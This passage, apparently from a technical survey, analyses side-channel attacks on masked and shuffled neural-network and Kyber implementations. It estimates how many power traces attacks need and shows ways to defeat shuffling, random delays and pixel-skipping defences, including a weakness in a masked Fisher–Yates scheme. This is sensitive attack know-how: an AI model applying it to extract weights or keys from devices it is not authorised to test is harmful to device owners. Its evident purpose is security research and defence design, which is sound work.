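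A device may need more noise than its masking order suggests, partly because it handles some values repeatedly. Belaïd and colleagues note that the probing model does not capture horizontal attacks, which exploit a value that the device handles many times in one run. They prefer the random probing model, in which every wire reveals its value with some small probability p, so a value that passes over many wires has many chances to leak. Jahandideh, Mennink and Batina (2026), in *Leakage-Diagrams, Importance Sampling, and Composition in the Random Probing Model*, likewise warn that, when noise is low, a higher masking order does not necessarily make an implementation more resistant if it processes many related values.

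Neural network inference is highly repetitive. In ModuloNET, the hardware rereads all the previous layer's activations from memory for each neuron in a hidden layer, so it reads the same stored share up to 1,024 times per inference. Suppose a single reading has an SNR of 0.0001. By the rule (1/SNR)ⁿ, an attack on two shares would take on the order of 100 million traces. If the noise in the 1,024 readings is independent, averaging them raises the SNR to about 0.1, and the estimate falls to about 100 traces. Real noise is partly shared between successive readings, so simple averaging would help less. Giving the shares a new mask between readings would prevent this averaging but would require more random numbers.

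### Combining two points

Most of the masked networks described so far are designed to resist only first-order attacks, so their security claims don't cover second-order ones. A second-order attack subtracts the average from each of the two shares' measurements, then multiplies the results. The average product is the covariance of the two measurements, which depends on the secret.

The attacker also needs the right leakage model. For example, a secret x from 0 to 3 can be split into the arithmetic shares m and x − m modulo 4. For each x, one can calculate the covariance of the two shares' Hamming weights over the four possible masks.

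| Secret x | Hamming weight of x | Covariance of the shares' Hamming weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.5 |

The secrets 1 and 2 have the same Hamming weight but different covariances, and 0 and 2 share a covariance even though their Hamming weights differ. An attacker who predicts the secret's Hamming weight, as in ordinary CPA, would therefore lose much of the signal.

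Ledger Donjon's *A Second-Order Side-Channel Attack on Masked Kyber768* describes this problem in a real attack. Kyber is a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys, designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack targeted a first-order masked version running on an ARM Cortex-M4. The Hamming-weight model failed completely. With a covariance model, the correct value ranked first among 3,329 candidates after about 200 traces, compared with 40 for the unprotected version. The 200 traces don't include the 100,000 runs the team recorded to find the two points. Magazin and Abdellatif have since released 200,000 traces of the masked version in *Open EM Side-Channel Dataset for ML-KEM (Kyber) Implementations* (2026), so others can try such attacks without a measurement setup.

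The same approach applies to a masked neuron. Kyber's masked code multiplies a known number by each share of a secret, whereas ModuloNET multiplies each share of a known input by a secret weight. In both cases, the attacker can calculate the expected covariance for every guess.

Second-order attacks have worked on two masked networks, MaskedNet and the rebuilt ModuloNET. A designer can respond by adding shares or combining masking with another defence. Dubey and colleagues chose shuffling and found that it impeded a straightforward second-order attack.

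### Deep-learning attacks

At higher orders, working out which points to use and how to combine them takes a lot of work. An attacker can instead train a neural network to do both, using traces labelled with the secret value. All the evidence on how well this works against masking comes from cryptography.

In 2022, Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner attacked Kyber software with up to six shares on an ARM Cortex-M4 (*Breaking a Fifth-Order Masked Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber by Copy-Paste*). Without needing to know the masks, they trained small networks to predict each bit of a secret 256-bit message directly from the parts of the trace where the processor handles the message's shares.

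Training got harder as the order increased, and above fourth order it rarely succeeded from random starting values. Dubrova and colleagues therefore copied the first layer's parameters, which indicate the important moments in the trace, from the network they had trained for the order below. They duplicated the parameters for the last share to cover the additional one, and started the remaining layers from random values.

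| Masking order | Bits recovered correctly | Whole messages recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.91% | 78.9% |
| 2 | 99.83% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 99.64% | 39.6% |
| 4 | 98.58% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 98.00% | 0.56% |

These figures are for one measurement of each message in each of four rotated positions, so that every bit is measured where it leaks strongly. With five repetitions and a majority vote, the success rate for whole messages at fifth order rose from 0.56% to 87%. The device draws new masks each time, which makes the errors more independent and the vote more effective.

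No higher-order masked version of Kyber was publicly available, so Dubrova and colleagues extended only the routine they wanted to attack. They found that this routine leaks at every order they tried, on a small processor that handles the shares one after another. A parallel accelerator would be noisier.

Masking does slow down the training of such attacks. Rousselot, Heydemann and colleagues (2025), in *Scoop*, found that training initially stalls on a plateau where the network barely improves. Training follows the slope of the error, which gets flatter as the masking order increases. Knowing one share without the others doesn't help to predict the secret, so a partial solution barely reduces the error. Their training method, Scoop, also uses the curvature of the error and favours solutions that rely on only a few points in the trace. On simulated traces, it reduced the training effort by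 the equivalent of one masking order.

Some reports of successful attacks may also be wrong. In *Is it Really Broken?* (2026), Rousselot and colleagues examined a claimed attack on a public set of power traces from a masked and shuffled version of AES. The guessing entropy had fallen as it would in a real attack, but the network had exploited only the fact that some of the values it was predicting were more common than others, and had learned nothing from the traces.

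Nobody appears to have published a deep-learning attack on a masked neural network. One obstacle is getting labelled traces. Anyone can encrypt a known message with a device's public key, so Dubrova and colleagues could train on the device they attacked. A network's weights are fixed and unknown, so the attacker would need a second device loaded with weights of their own choosing. If the chip runs any network its owner loads, the attacker may be able to buy another. Small errors would also matter less than they do against Kyber, where getting 98% of bits right almost never yields a complete message. In a binarized network, the same accuracy would leave only one weight in fifty wrong.

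## Shuffling the order of operations

Shuffling randomizes when a chip handles its values but, unlike masking, leaves the values themselves unchanged. At each inference, the chip runs a set of independent operations in a new random order, so an attacker who lines up many traces finds different operations at the same point in different traces. The network gives the same answer, apart from tiny rounding differences if it adds floating-point numbers.

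### Reordering neurons and reordering multiplications

A device can compute the neurons within a layer in any order, since they are independent. In a layer of ten neurons, each neuron's computation can fall into any of ten time slots. The multiplications within each neuron keep their usual order, so its partial sums do not change.

A device can also reorder the multiplications within a neuron, which changes the partial sums as well. Suppose a neuron's three products are 20, 42 and 5. In the usual order, the register holds 20, then 62, then 67. If the device computes the third product first, then the first and the second, the register holds 5, then 25, then 67. An attacker who predicts 62 for the second step will be wrong in two traces out of three, even with the right weights. In a neuron with 16 inputs, the register can hold any of 12,870 different sums halfway through.

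Shuffling the multiplications doesn't change the individual products or the final sum. A microcontroller usually computes each product in a separate register before adding it to the total, and an attacker can predict that product without knowing any other weight. If the attacker sets all the inputs but one to zero, the final sum is just the remaining product plus the bias, so shuffling provides very little protection.

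### Why the number of traces rises by N² or by N

Suppose an operation is equally likely to run in any of N slots. A given slot then contains that operation in only one trace out of N, and in the rest it contains an operation whose power draw is unrelated to the attacker's prediction. The covariance between prediction and measurement therefore falls by a factor of N, while the variance of the measurement stays about the same, so the correlation drops from ρ to ρ/N. Since the number of traces needed for the attack grows as 1/ρ², it rises by a factor of N².

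The attacker can do better by adding up the power in all N slots of each trace. The total always includes the target operation, so the covariance returns to its full value. But it also includes the other operations' power, which multiplies the variance by N and the standard deviation by √N. The correlation is therefore ρ/√N, and the attacker needs only N times as many traces as without shuffling. *Higher-order Masking and Shuffling for Software Implementations of Block Ciphers* (Rivain, Prouff and Doget, 2009) proves this result for power measurements that are independent and identically distributed.

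For N = 64, the two factors are 4,096 and 64. An attack that has a correlation of 0.1 and needs 2,800 traces without shuffling would need about 11.5 million traces using one slot, but only about 179,000 using the sum of all the slots. Summing the slots is often called windowing. *Practical Evaluation of DPA Countermeasures on Reconfigurable Hardware* (2011) reports that shuffling on an FPGA could be defeated with either more traces or windowing.

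The factor of N assumes that the other operations are unrelated to the prediction. Within a neuron, each multiplication uses a different input, so the attacker can ensure this by choosing the inputs independently. But the neurons of a layer all multiply the same inputs. If the attacker adds up the slots of ten shuffled neurons, the total contains the target input multiplied by ten different weights, and all ten products are correlated with that input. The attacker would face much the same problem as in the FPGA experiments on parallel neurons, where CPA failed with eight or more. Shuffling neurons may therefore resist summing better than shuffling the same number of multiplications.

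The factor of N is also not a guaranteed minimum. *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks* (Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues, 2012) simulated an attacker who has already studied the chip's power draw. For each slot, this attacker calculates how likely the measurement would be if the target operation had run there, and combines these probabilities instead of the raw measurements. This took fewer traces than summing the measurements when there was little noise, but the difference disappeared when there was a lot. The paper concluded that shuffling can amplify the noise in a device's measurements but can't replace it.

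### Shuffling in microcontroller software

Brosch, Probst and Sigl added shuffling to a neural network on a microcontroller in *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling* (2022). They calculated how much shuffling increases the attacker's effort and demonstrated an increase with real measurements. They concluded that shuffling makes it infeasible to attack a commonly used kind of network in a reasonable amount of time.

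*Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) describes software for an ARM Cortex-M4 chip that shuffled both the neurons and the multiplications within each neuron. The software also guarded against attackers who set the other inputs to zero. For a small network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons, the theory predicted that an attack would need about 47 million EM measurements.

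The N² rule can produce a figure of this size. The first layer has 15 × 10 = 150 multiplications, and 150² is 22,500, so 47 million traces would correspond to about 2,100 without shuffling. If the factor were N, the same attack would need only about 310,000 traces. That is probably too low, because the neurons share their inputs, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on the attack the defender assumes.

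Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023) reported in *BlackJack* that this small network took 18% longer to run with shuffling. On seven larger models, they found that software shuffling had overheads of 40% to 271%, averaging 101%. Their software draws a new order of multiplications for every neuron, so it does roughly as many random swaps as multiplications. Convolutional layers had lower overheads because they use each weight many times.

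### BlackJack and the claim of M! traces

Ganesan and colleagues designed BlackJack, a small circuit inside the processor that generates a shuffled order with less overhead. They argue that shuffling M weights forces an attacker to collect roughly M! traces, to account for every possible order. For a neuron with 64 weights, they calculate that collecting that many would take 4 × 10⁷⁸ years at 1,000 traces per second.

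CPA doesn't require traces of every order, however. It works if the target multiplication falls into the same slot often enough, and with 64 equally likely slots this happens in one trace out of 64. Their own attack on an unshuffled network took 100 traces. With 64 shuffled weights, the N² rule gives 409,600 traces, which would take about seven minutes at their rate. Summing would reduce this to 6,400 traces, or about six seconds. Even for the 5,760 inputs of their largest layer, the estimates are 38 days without summing and ten minutes with it. These are rough estimates for recovering single products, but the trace counts are so far below M! that the exact constants don't matter.

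The experiment in the paper does not support the factorial either. It used an ARM M0+ microcontroller without the BlackJack circuit, so the team calculated a new order for each run and loaded it before recording the traces. For 16 weights, the attack succeeded in 30 traces without shuffling. With shuffling, wrong values ranked first after 200 traces and still did after 1,000. Under the N² rule, CPA on a single slot would need about 7,700 traces, so the attack should have failed at 1,000 anyway. A summing attack might have succeeded after about 480.

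In a related test, Ganesan and colleagues built a copy of a shuffled digit-reading network from the weights they had recovered. The copy had an accuracy of 11.7%, compared with 92.9% for the original, so shuffling stopped that attack with the number of traces used.

The BlackJack circuit divides the weights into bins and keeps a counter for each bin, instead of storing a complete shuffled list, which would have increased the chip's area by 61%. With ten weights in two bins, for example, one counter starts at 0 and the other at 5. The circuit repeatedly picks a counter at random, outputs its value and increases it by one, until both bins are empty. The weights within each bin always come out in the same order, so there are 252 possible orders instead of 3.6 million.

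The actual design has 16 bins. For 64 weights, this still leaves about 10⁶⁷ orders, but a given weight is far from equally likely to land in each slot. The first multiplication always uses the first weight of one of the 16 bins, so each of these weights is in the first slot in one trace out of 16. The N² rule then gives a factor of 256 instead of 4,096, and this factor doesn't grow with the number of weights in the neuron. Weights further along in a bin are harder to attack because they are spread over more slots. Shuffling the neurons with a second set of counters, as BlackJack does, also makes the attack harder.

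BlackJack adds little overhead. In simulations, it increased running time by an average of 0.56%, and the design, including its random number generator, needs 2.46% more area and 3.28% more power. But it has to be built into the chip, so it can't protect microcontrollers already on the market.

### Shuffling instructions in ShuffleV

BlackJack requires programmers to mark the loops they want to shuffle. *ShuffleV* (Narkthong, Luo and Xu, 2025) avoids this by modifying Ibex, an open-source RISC-V processor, to shuffle its own instructions. The modified processor holds the next few instructions in a buffer and randomly picks one to run from those that don't depend on earlier ones. Extra registers mean that two unrelated calculations don't have to wait for each other when the program stores their results in the same place.

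ShuffleV can run existing programs without changes, but it can't reorder the additions in a neuron. Each addition depends on the previous total, so the partial sums always appear in the same order with the same values, and only their timing changes. In tests on a neural network, multiply-accumulate operations shifted by anywhere from about 13 cycles earlier to 19 cycles later. An attacker therefore has a few dozen cycles to search, compared with hundreds of slots in a large layer whose multiplications are fully shuffled.

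Narkthong and colleagues tested a four-instruction buffer on an FPGA at 50 MHz, using a million EM traces of a weighted sum with five weights. On the original processor, CPA recovered each weight with 150 to 670 traces. With shuffling, CPA needed 45,000 to 130,000 traces to narrow each of the first four weights to five equally good candidates, and it failed on the fifth. The team attributes the exposure of the early weights to the trigger signal they used to mark the start of the computation, a signal that a real attacker wouldn't have.

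They then added dummy instructions, harmless operations whose results the processor discards, at random intervals of up to 16 real instructions. The attack then failed on all five weights. Shuffling alone made the weighted sum 13.7% slower, and shuffling with dummy instructions made it 41.8% slower. On six image-recognition networks with up to 25.6 million parameters, shuffling alone took 9% to 13% more cycles. ShuffleV also increases the number of lookup tables in the test system by about 23%. A neural network inference used 14% more energy with shuffling alone and 22% more with dummy instructions as well.

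### Shuffling loops in PermuteV

*PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, December 2025) returns to shuffling loops, using a modified compiler to find them. The compiler checks whether the steps of a loop can run in any order and, if so, replaces some instructions with new ones that fetch a shuffled index. Because the loop has no more instructions than before, it takes almost no extra time. The hardware needs 4.12% more lookup tables for blocks of four steps and 6.42% more for blocks of eight.

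To keep the circuit small, the processor shuffles the loop's steps in blocks of four or eight. It starts at a random step, runs the first block in random order, then moves on to the next. With 16 steps, blocks of four and a starting point of 3, it runs steps 3 to 6 in random order, then 7 to 10, and so on, wrapping around at the end. The random starting point makes every step nearly equally likely to run in any slot.

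Narkthong and Xu attacked a weighted sum with 16 weights using a million EM traces. An attacker who had to work through the weights in order recovered only the first. A much stronger attacker, who already knew all the earlier weights when attacking the next one, recovered ten weights with blocks of four, and four weights with blocks of eight. The table gives the number of traces for four of the weights.

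| Weight | Original processor | Blocks of four | Blocks of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 213 | 50,000 | 5,238 |
| Eighth | 224 | 121,000 | 54,000 |
| Ninth | 236 | Failed | Failed |
| Sixteenth | 167 | 1,129 | 2,159 |

The N² rule explains much of this pattern. The first weight runs first in about one trace out of 16, so recovering it should take 256 times as many traces, or about 54,500. The attack with blocks of four took 50,000, although the one with blocks of eight took far fewer. The total after the first eight weights appears in the eighth slot only if the loop starts at the beginning, which happens in one trace out of 16. With blocks of eight, the order within the block doesn't affect that total, and the attack took 54,000 traces, close to the predicted 57,000. For the ninth weight, the loop must start at the beginning and the ninth weight must come first in its block, so the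 predicted total appears much less often. The last weight was easy to recover because the final sum is the same in every trace.

All these attacks predicted the running total. In the sample code for PermuteV, the processor first computes each product in a separate register, and an attacker who targets the products doesn't need to know any other weight. If the products leak as strongly as the totals, the N² rule suggests that all 16 weights could be recovered within about 280,000 traces. Larger loops would be harder to attack, but the paper's results for up to 64 steps do not cover attacks on the products.

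### The order is also a secret

The estimates so far assume that the attacker learns nothing about the order. But the device draws power when it generates the order, stores it and uses it to fetch each weight and input. An attacker who can read the order from a power trace can put the operations back in sequence and attack them as if they hadn't been shuffled.

Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues studied this problem on an 8-bit microcontroller running AES, which has 16 similar operations to shuffle. One method that takes little computation is to start at a random operation and continue in the usual order, which gives only 16 possible orders. Against CPA on a single slot, this is as good as a full shuffle, because each operation is still equally likely to be in any slot. But each of the 16 steps leaks a little information about the same starting point, and an attacker can easily test all 16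 possibilities against the combined leakage. In their experiment, an attacker who had studied the chip beforehand broke this version as easily as an unprotected one.

A full shuffle of 16 operations has about 2 × 10¹³ possible orders, too many to test for every trace, so the attacker has to combine the hints in weaker ways. The factorial number of orders therefore makes the order harder to guess but does not help against CPA. Ganesan and colleagues point out that the shuffled accelerator by Dubey and colleagues randomizes only the starting point.

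Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues found that the microcontroller's registers drew slightly different amounts of power, so the traces contained information about which operation was running. Protecting the circuit that generates the order would not remove this leakage, because it doesn't come from handling the order.

### How Fisher–Yates gives away its random numbers

Software usually generates a shuffled order with the Fisher–Yates algorithm. It starts with a list of the numbers from 0 to N − 1 and works backwards from the last position. At each position i, it picks a random position j from 0 to i and swaps the two entries. For example, if the list is 0, 1, 2, 3 and the algorithm picks j = 1 at position 3, the list becomes 0, 3, 2, 1. Picking j = 0 at position 2 then gives 2, 3, 0, 1, and picking j = 1 at position 1 changes nothing. If the choices of j are perfectly random, all 24 orders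 of this list are equally likely.

The weak point is the choice of j. The device draws a large random number r and computes

j = r mod (i + 1)

which is the remainder when r is divided by i + 1. The ARM M0+ has no circuit for division, so it runs a routine that repeatedly shifts and subtracts. The number of steps and the power drawn in each step depend on the two numbers.

Ganesan and colleagues used this to recover the order from a single trace. One trace is enough because a division takes many cycles on this chip, whereas a multiplication takes only one. The attacker already knows i + 1, because it decreases by one each time. The duration of the division narrows down r. The team then identified r from the shape of the power trace with 100% accuracy, using a separate classifier for each combination of duration and divisor. The attacker can calculate j from r and i + 1, and with every j can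 repeat the swaps to find out which multiplication is in which slot.

BlackJack avoids the division by making the number of bins a power of two, so four random bits can select one of 16. It also keeps the next index in a processor register, because the memory bus leaks strongly. A formal check of the circuit found no leakage. Fisher–Yates is still used for neural networks, though. *Cracking the AI Nut*, a 2025 poster by Wu, Wu and colleagues, applies it to the handling of a network's output.

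### A masked version of Fisher–Yates

Puškáč and colleagues set out to repair the algorithm in software, so that it could protect ordinary microcontrollers. For each divisor m = i + 1, their version stores two secret numbers a and b whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by m. It then draws two random numbers, r and r′, and computes j in two steps:

t = (r·a + r′·m) mod m
j = t·b mod m

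The term r′·m disappears in the first step because it is a multiple of m. The second step cancels a, so j is again the remainder of r. For example, let m = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. These values of a and b work because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. With r = 10 and r′ = 4, the device divides 30 + 28 = 58 by 7 and gets the remainder t = 2. Then 2 × 5 = 10 leaves a remainder of j = 3, which is also the remainder of r.

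Only the first step uses a division. An attacker who observes it may learn 58 and 2, but needs b to calculate j. The second step uses Blakely's method, which multiplies without dividing. It goes through the bits of t from left to right. For each bit, it doubles the running result, adds b if the bit is 1, and then subtracts m, up to twice, while the result is m or more. In the example, t is 2, which is 10 in binary. The first bit gives 5. For the second bit, doubling gives 10, and subtracting 7 leaves 3.

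The team tested the repair with CPA on a Cortex-M4 running a network with seven inputs. Without shuffling, the attack recovered a weight with a few hundred traces. With shuffling, it failed to recover the weight with 50,000 traces but still revealed its sign. If the unshuffled attack takes 500 traces, the N² rule for seven slots predicts that the shuffled one needs at most about 25,000, so the network resisted the attack for longer than predicted. This is possibly because the attacker looked for the product in all seven slots, where partial sums containing that product can favour wrong guesses. The team did not test an attack that sums over the slots. They also did not repeat the attack on the division, and support the claim that the repair stops it only with a written argument.

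That argument has a gap, because the attacker doesn't have to guess all the secret numbers at once. Puškáč and colleagues estimate that for layers of up to 20 neurons, trying every combination would take about 2⁴⁵ attempts, or a million years at one per second. But the first swap alone determines which multiplication runs last, and its j depends only on t and on one secret number b. Their analysis assumes that the attacker can learn t and that b stays the same over many inferences. The same multiplication therefore runs last in all traces with the same t for the first swap. An attacker could sort the traces by t, use CPA on the last slot of each group, and then work backwards through the other slots. New secret numbers for every inference would prevent this, but the device would have to generate them each time.

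The repair adds little computation. Generating a shuffled order takes about 2.5 times as long for 100 inputs and 3.4 times as long for 1,000, but generating the order is a small part of an inference. Compared with ordinary Fisher–Yates shuffling, the whole network takes 4% longer with layers of 100 neurons and 0.49% longer with layers of 1,000. Compared with no shuffling, the overhead is between 4% and 10%. The secret numbers are stored in two arrays, each with two fewer entries than the largest layer has neurons. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, the arrays hold 1,996 numbers, far fewer than the layer's million weights.

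These overheads are much lower than the 40% to 271% that Ganesan and colleagues measured for software shuffling, largely because the repaired version generates one order per layer and uses it for every neuron. Reusing the order also helps an attacker. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the device loads the same sequence of indices from memory 1,000 times during one inference, and the attacker can average measurements of these loads to learn the order without observing the division.

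## Random delays, dummy operations and skipped operations

Shuffling changes the order of a fixed set of operations. A device can also vary the timing of its operations by pausing at random, running dummy operations whose results it discards, or skipping some operations. Smart card designers used such methods long before anyone applied them to neural networks. In 2000, Clavier, Coron and Dabbous examined attacks on chips with random interruptions and noted that such protections increase the attacker's workload but do not make attacks infeasible.

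### What misaligned traces do to CPA

Random delays weaken CPA in the same way as shuffling, because the target operation occurs in any given clock cycle in only some of the traces. If p̂ is the share of traces in which it occurs in its most likely cycle, the attack needs 1/p̂² times as many traces. For shuffling, p̂ = 1/N, which gives the N² rule.

In *Analysis and Improvement of the Random Delay Countermeasure of CHES 2009* (2010), Coron and Kizhvatov used this rule to compare ways of choosing the delays. For a given average delay, an even spread is best. If delays are spread evenly over 100 cycles, they average about 50 cycles, and CPA needs 10,000 times as many traces as it would without delays. A delay of either 0 or 100 cycles has the same average and a larger variance, but CPA needs only four times as many traces because half of them stay aligned.

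A single long delay is easy to undo because the attacker can shift the traces into alignment. Designers instead scatter many short delays through the program. If these are independent, long and short ones largely cancel out, and the total stays close to its average. Floating Mean, a 2009 method, avoids this by drawing a new average for each run, so that the delays within a run are all fairly short or all fairly long. On an 8-bit chip running AES, CPA needed about 45,000 traces against Floating Mean and 2,500 against independent delays. Coron and Kizhvatov found that the total delay still bunched around 16 values because the average was always a whole number. They fixed this by drawing the average in finer steps.

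### Removing the delays from the trace

These figures assume that the attacker leaves the delays in the traces. Durvaux, Renauld and colleagues cut the delays out in *Efficient Removal of Random Delays from Embedded Software Implementations*, attacking the same kind of protected AES program on a similar 8-bit chip. Each delay began with 16 cycles of setup and then repeated a three-cycle loop, which made a short, regular pattern in the trace.

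To find the delays reliably, they modeled the program as a hidden Markov model, a chain of states that can be observed only through noisy measurements. The chain had about 6,000 states, each standing for one clock cycle of an instruction, and it branched wherever a delay loop could either repeat or end. The standard Viterbi algorithm then found the most probable path through the chain for each trace. For a single clock cycle, the best match among 26 candidates was right only 29% of the time. But the program fixes the order of everything except the number of loops, so the path as a whole was almost always right.

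With the delays removed, CPA needed about 100 traces, the same as on the unprotected program. Durvaux and colleagues then added enough artificial noise that attacking the unprotected program took about 10,000 traces, and they still found the right length for 95% of the delays. The delays began to help only at higher noise levels, so they did not protect low-noise chips, which need protection most.

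In simulations, the algorithm could still locate the real AES instructions even when the delays were made of random instructions rather than a regular pattern. Delays that imitate the surrounding code still need recognizable instructions to start and stop them. A device could hide its dummy operations completely by running every operation n times, once on real data and n − 1 times on dummy data. The program would then take n times as long, and an attacker who added up the power at all n moments would need only about n times as many traces as without the dummies.

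A defence of this kind therefore depends on attackers being unable to tell dummy, skipped or delayed steps from real ones. An attacker who can tell them apart can realign the traces before starting CPA, and p̂ no longer matters. The same applies to ShuffleV's dummy instructions. Attackers have several tools for finding the real operations. *A Deep-Learning Technique to Locate Cryptographic Operations in Side-Channel Traces* (2024), for example, uses deep learning to find encryptions in traces with random delays. A neural network may be easier to attack this way than a cipher, because it repeats the same short loop thousands of times and gives the attacker many examples of a real MAC.

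### Delaying the activation function

The first random delays designed for a neural network protect its architecture rather than its weights. In *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*, Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023) set out to stop the timing analysis that CSI NN had used to identify activation functions. They repeated that analysis on an ARM Cortex-M4 running at 7 MHz, with 2,000 random inputs between −2 and 2 for each function. Sigmoid and tanh take over 20 times as long as ReLU because they compute exponentials, while ReLU only compares its input with zero. The time they take also depends on the input.

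The defence adds a random delay, drawn from a normal distribution, to each activation. Breier and colleagues set the average delay to roughly the running time of the slowest function, so that a delayed ReLU could take as long as an undelayed tanh. They give this average as 0.6 milliseconds, but the measured times rose by about 6.3 milliseconds. The table shows the average time in milliseconds, with the shortest and longest times in brackets.

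| Function | Without delays | With delays |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.021 (0.021–0.021) | 6.31 (2.69–9.93) |
| Sigmoid | 0.449 (0.392–0.485) | 6.72 (3.11–10.01) |
| Tanh | 0.517 (0.438–0.599) | 6.81 (3.40–9.88) |

The team then ran a t-test on execution times, with 5,000 runs on a fixed input and 5,000 on random inputs. All three functions exceeded the threshold of 4.5 without delays and stayed below it with them.

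This test shows that the delays hide the input, but not that they hide the function. An attacker trying to identify the function has to compare ReLU with sigmoid, and their averages in the table still differ by 0.41 milliseconds. If the standard deviation is about 1 millisecond, as the ranges suggest, a t-test on 2,000 timings of each function would score about 12. Sigmoid and tanh are closer together, so separating them would take several thousand timings. A random delay with the same distribution for every function can't remove these differences, because it raises all the averages by the same amount.

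A more general weakness of the t-test is that it compares only averages, so it can miss leakage that changes the spread or shape of the measurements. In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) compared whole distributions with the Anderson–Darling test and found leakage in a shuffled network at time points where the t-test had found none. Using two time points selected with this test, they recovered the exponent byte of a weight.

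Breier and colleagues estimate the overhead for the last layer of VGG-19, an image-recognition network. Each neuron in that layer receives the outputs of 4,096 others. On their chip, a multiplication and an addition together took about 23 microseconds, so the weighted sum takes roughly 94 milliseconds. The delay adds between 2.8% and 11% to this time, depending on its length. The relative overhead is much higher for neurons with fewer inputs. A neuron with 100 inputs would need about 2.3 milliseconds for its weighted sum, and the average delay would nearly quadruple that time.

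### Making every activation take the same time

All four members of the 2023 team later worked on a paper that broke this approach. In *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) added similar delays to faster versions of the three functions on a Cortex-M4 at 84 MHz. They could no longer tell the timings apart by eye. They then recorded 10,000 timings of each function and calculated their average and variance. The averages were a little over 2 microseconds apart, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 microseconds. To identify an unknown function, they calculated which function's average and variance best fitted its timings, and the right one stood out after about 2,000 timings.

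Their replacement makes every function take the same number of clock cycles. It approximates tanh by a fraction that always needs the same additions and multiplications and one division. Sigmoid can use the same fraction, because

sigmoid(x) = ½ + ½·tanh(x/2)

For large inputs, where both functions are almost flat, the code also prepares the limiting value. It then selects the right result with bit operations instead of a branch, so it runs the same instructions for every input. ReLU needs none of this arithmetic, but the code still computes the fraction as a dummy operation and ignores the result.

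All three functions then took exactly 88 cycles for every input tested. The originals took about 12 cycles for ReLU, 221 for sigmoid and 403 for tanh, so sigmoid and tanh became faster and ReLU became slower. A version that also covers GELU and Swish (x times its sigmoid) takes 108 cycles for each of the five functions. For inputs between −8 and 8, the approximations of sigmoid and tanh were off by less than 0.0001.

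This padding removes the timing difference that the delays only obscured. It doesn't guarantee equal power consumption, because the functions still compute different values and ReLU discards its fraction. Tyvodar and colleagues used real arithmetic for most of the padding, partly because a long run of empty instructions wouldn't look like a normal computation.

### Skipping unimportant pixels

*MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye et al., 2025) proposes protecting the weights by skipping some multiply-accumulate operations (MACs). Image-recognition networks usually still work when part of the image is missing, so at each inference the device ignores a random selection of pixels and skips their MACs in the first layer. The remaining MACs then run earlier, and the partial sums change in a way that an attacker can't predict without knowing which pixels the device skipped.

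Ding and colleagues protect only the first layer, where an attack normally starts. As with masking only some layers, this doesn't stop an attacker who can read that layer's outputs directly from the trace.

Skipping pixels at random reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the accuracy of the network MobileNetV2 fell from 93.2% to 88.2% when the device kept each pixel with a probability of 50%. Ding and colleagues therefore trained a map of the most important pixels, which are mostly near the centre of the image. The device never skips these pixels. In the recommended setting, it always keeps the most important 40% and keeps each of the others half the time, so it keeps 70% on average. The table compares this with keeping 70% of pixels at random.

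| Network | Accuracy without defence | Random 70% | Important pixels always kept | Added running time with the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 93.2% | 89.9% | 91.5% | 0.61% |
| DenseNet121 | 94.1% | 88.7% | 91.5% | 0.58% |
| GoogleNet | 92.8% | 89.3% | 90.2% | 2.23% |

The defence adds little time because it changes only one layer and the skipped MACs partly offset the extra checks. By Ding and colleagues' count of clock cycles, a protected first layer without the map is faster than an unprotected one if the device keeps fewer than 45% of the pixels. They compare their overhead with MaskedNet's 127%, but MaskedNet masks every layer.

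### Exponential or linear protection

Suppose the device keeps each pixel with probability ½ and the attacker wants the fifth weight. Each of the four earlier MACs either runs or doesn't, which gives 16 equally likely patterns. The fifth MAC runs half the time, so the attacker's prediction is correct and correctly timed in one trace out of 32. By the 1/p̂² rule, the attack then needs 32² = 1,024 times as many traces. This factor quadruples with each further weight. Ding and colleagues consider a factor of 1,000 sufficient protection, because it turns an attack with 1,000 traces into one with a million. EM measurements on a Cortex-M4 at 168 MHz matched the formula well.

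The measurements confirm the formula only for an attacker who uses one pattern at a time. But many patterns put the target MAC at the same moment. For example, the fifth weight's MAC comes third whenever exactly two of the four earlier MACs run. Ding and colleagues also calculated a limit for an attacker who can combine all the patterns that share a moment. The table gives the results of both their formulas for several weights, with each pixel kept half the time.

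| Position of the weight | Increase in traces, one pattern | Increase in traces, all patterns at one moment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 28 |
| 10 | About 1 million | 66 |
| 160 | About 10⁹⁶ | About 1,000 |
| 864 | About 10⁵²⁰ | About 5,400 |

The increase in the last column is roughly 6.3 times the weight's position, so it grows linearly rather than exponentially. Ding and colleagues call this attacker theoretical because combining so many predictions would be difficult. They add that the first layer of MobileNetV2 has 864 weights, so the increase would still exceed a factor of 1,000 for most of them. They estimate that an attacker needs about 70% of the layer's weights for a useful copy, but the increase stays below roughly 1,000 only for the first 160, which are less than a fifth of the layer.

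An attacker who chooses the images may have an easier method, which also works against shuffled multiplications. If every pixel but one is zero, the neuron's final total depends on a single weight in the half of the traces where the device kept that pixel. If the attacker can align the traces where the device computes that total, then by the 1/p̂² rule the attack needs only four times as many traces as it would without the defence, whatever the weight's position. Ding and colleagues let their attacker control the inputs but did not test this attack.

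### Reading the skips from the trace

The attack that did break MACPruning exploited the fact that the power trace shows what the device skipped, which both formulas leave out. The original code was not public, so Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026), in *Double Strike*, wrote their own version of the defence and ran it on a Cortex-M4.

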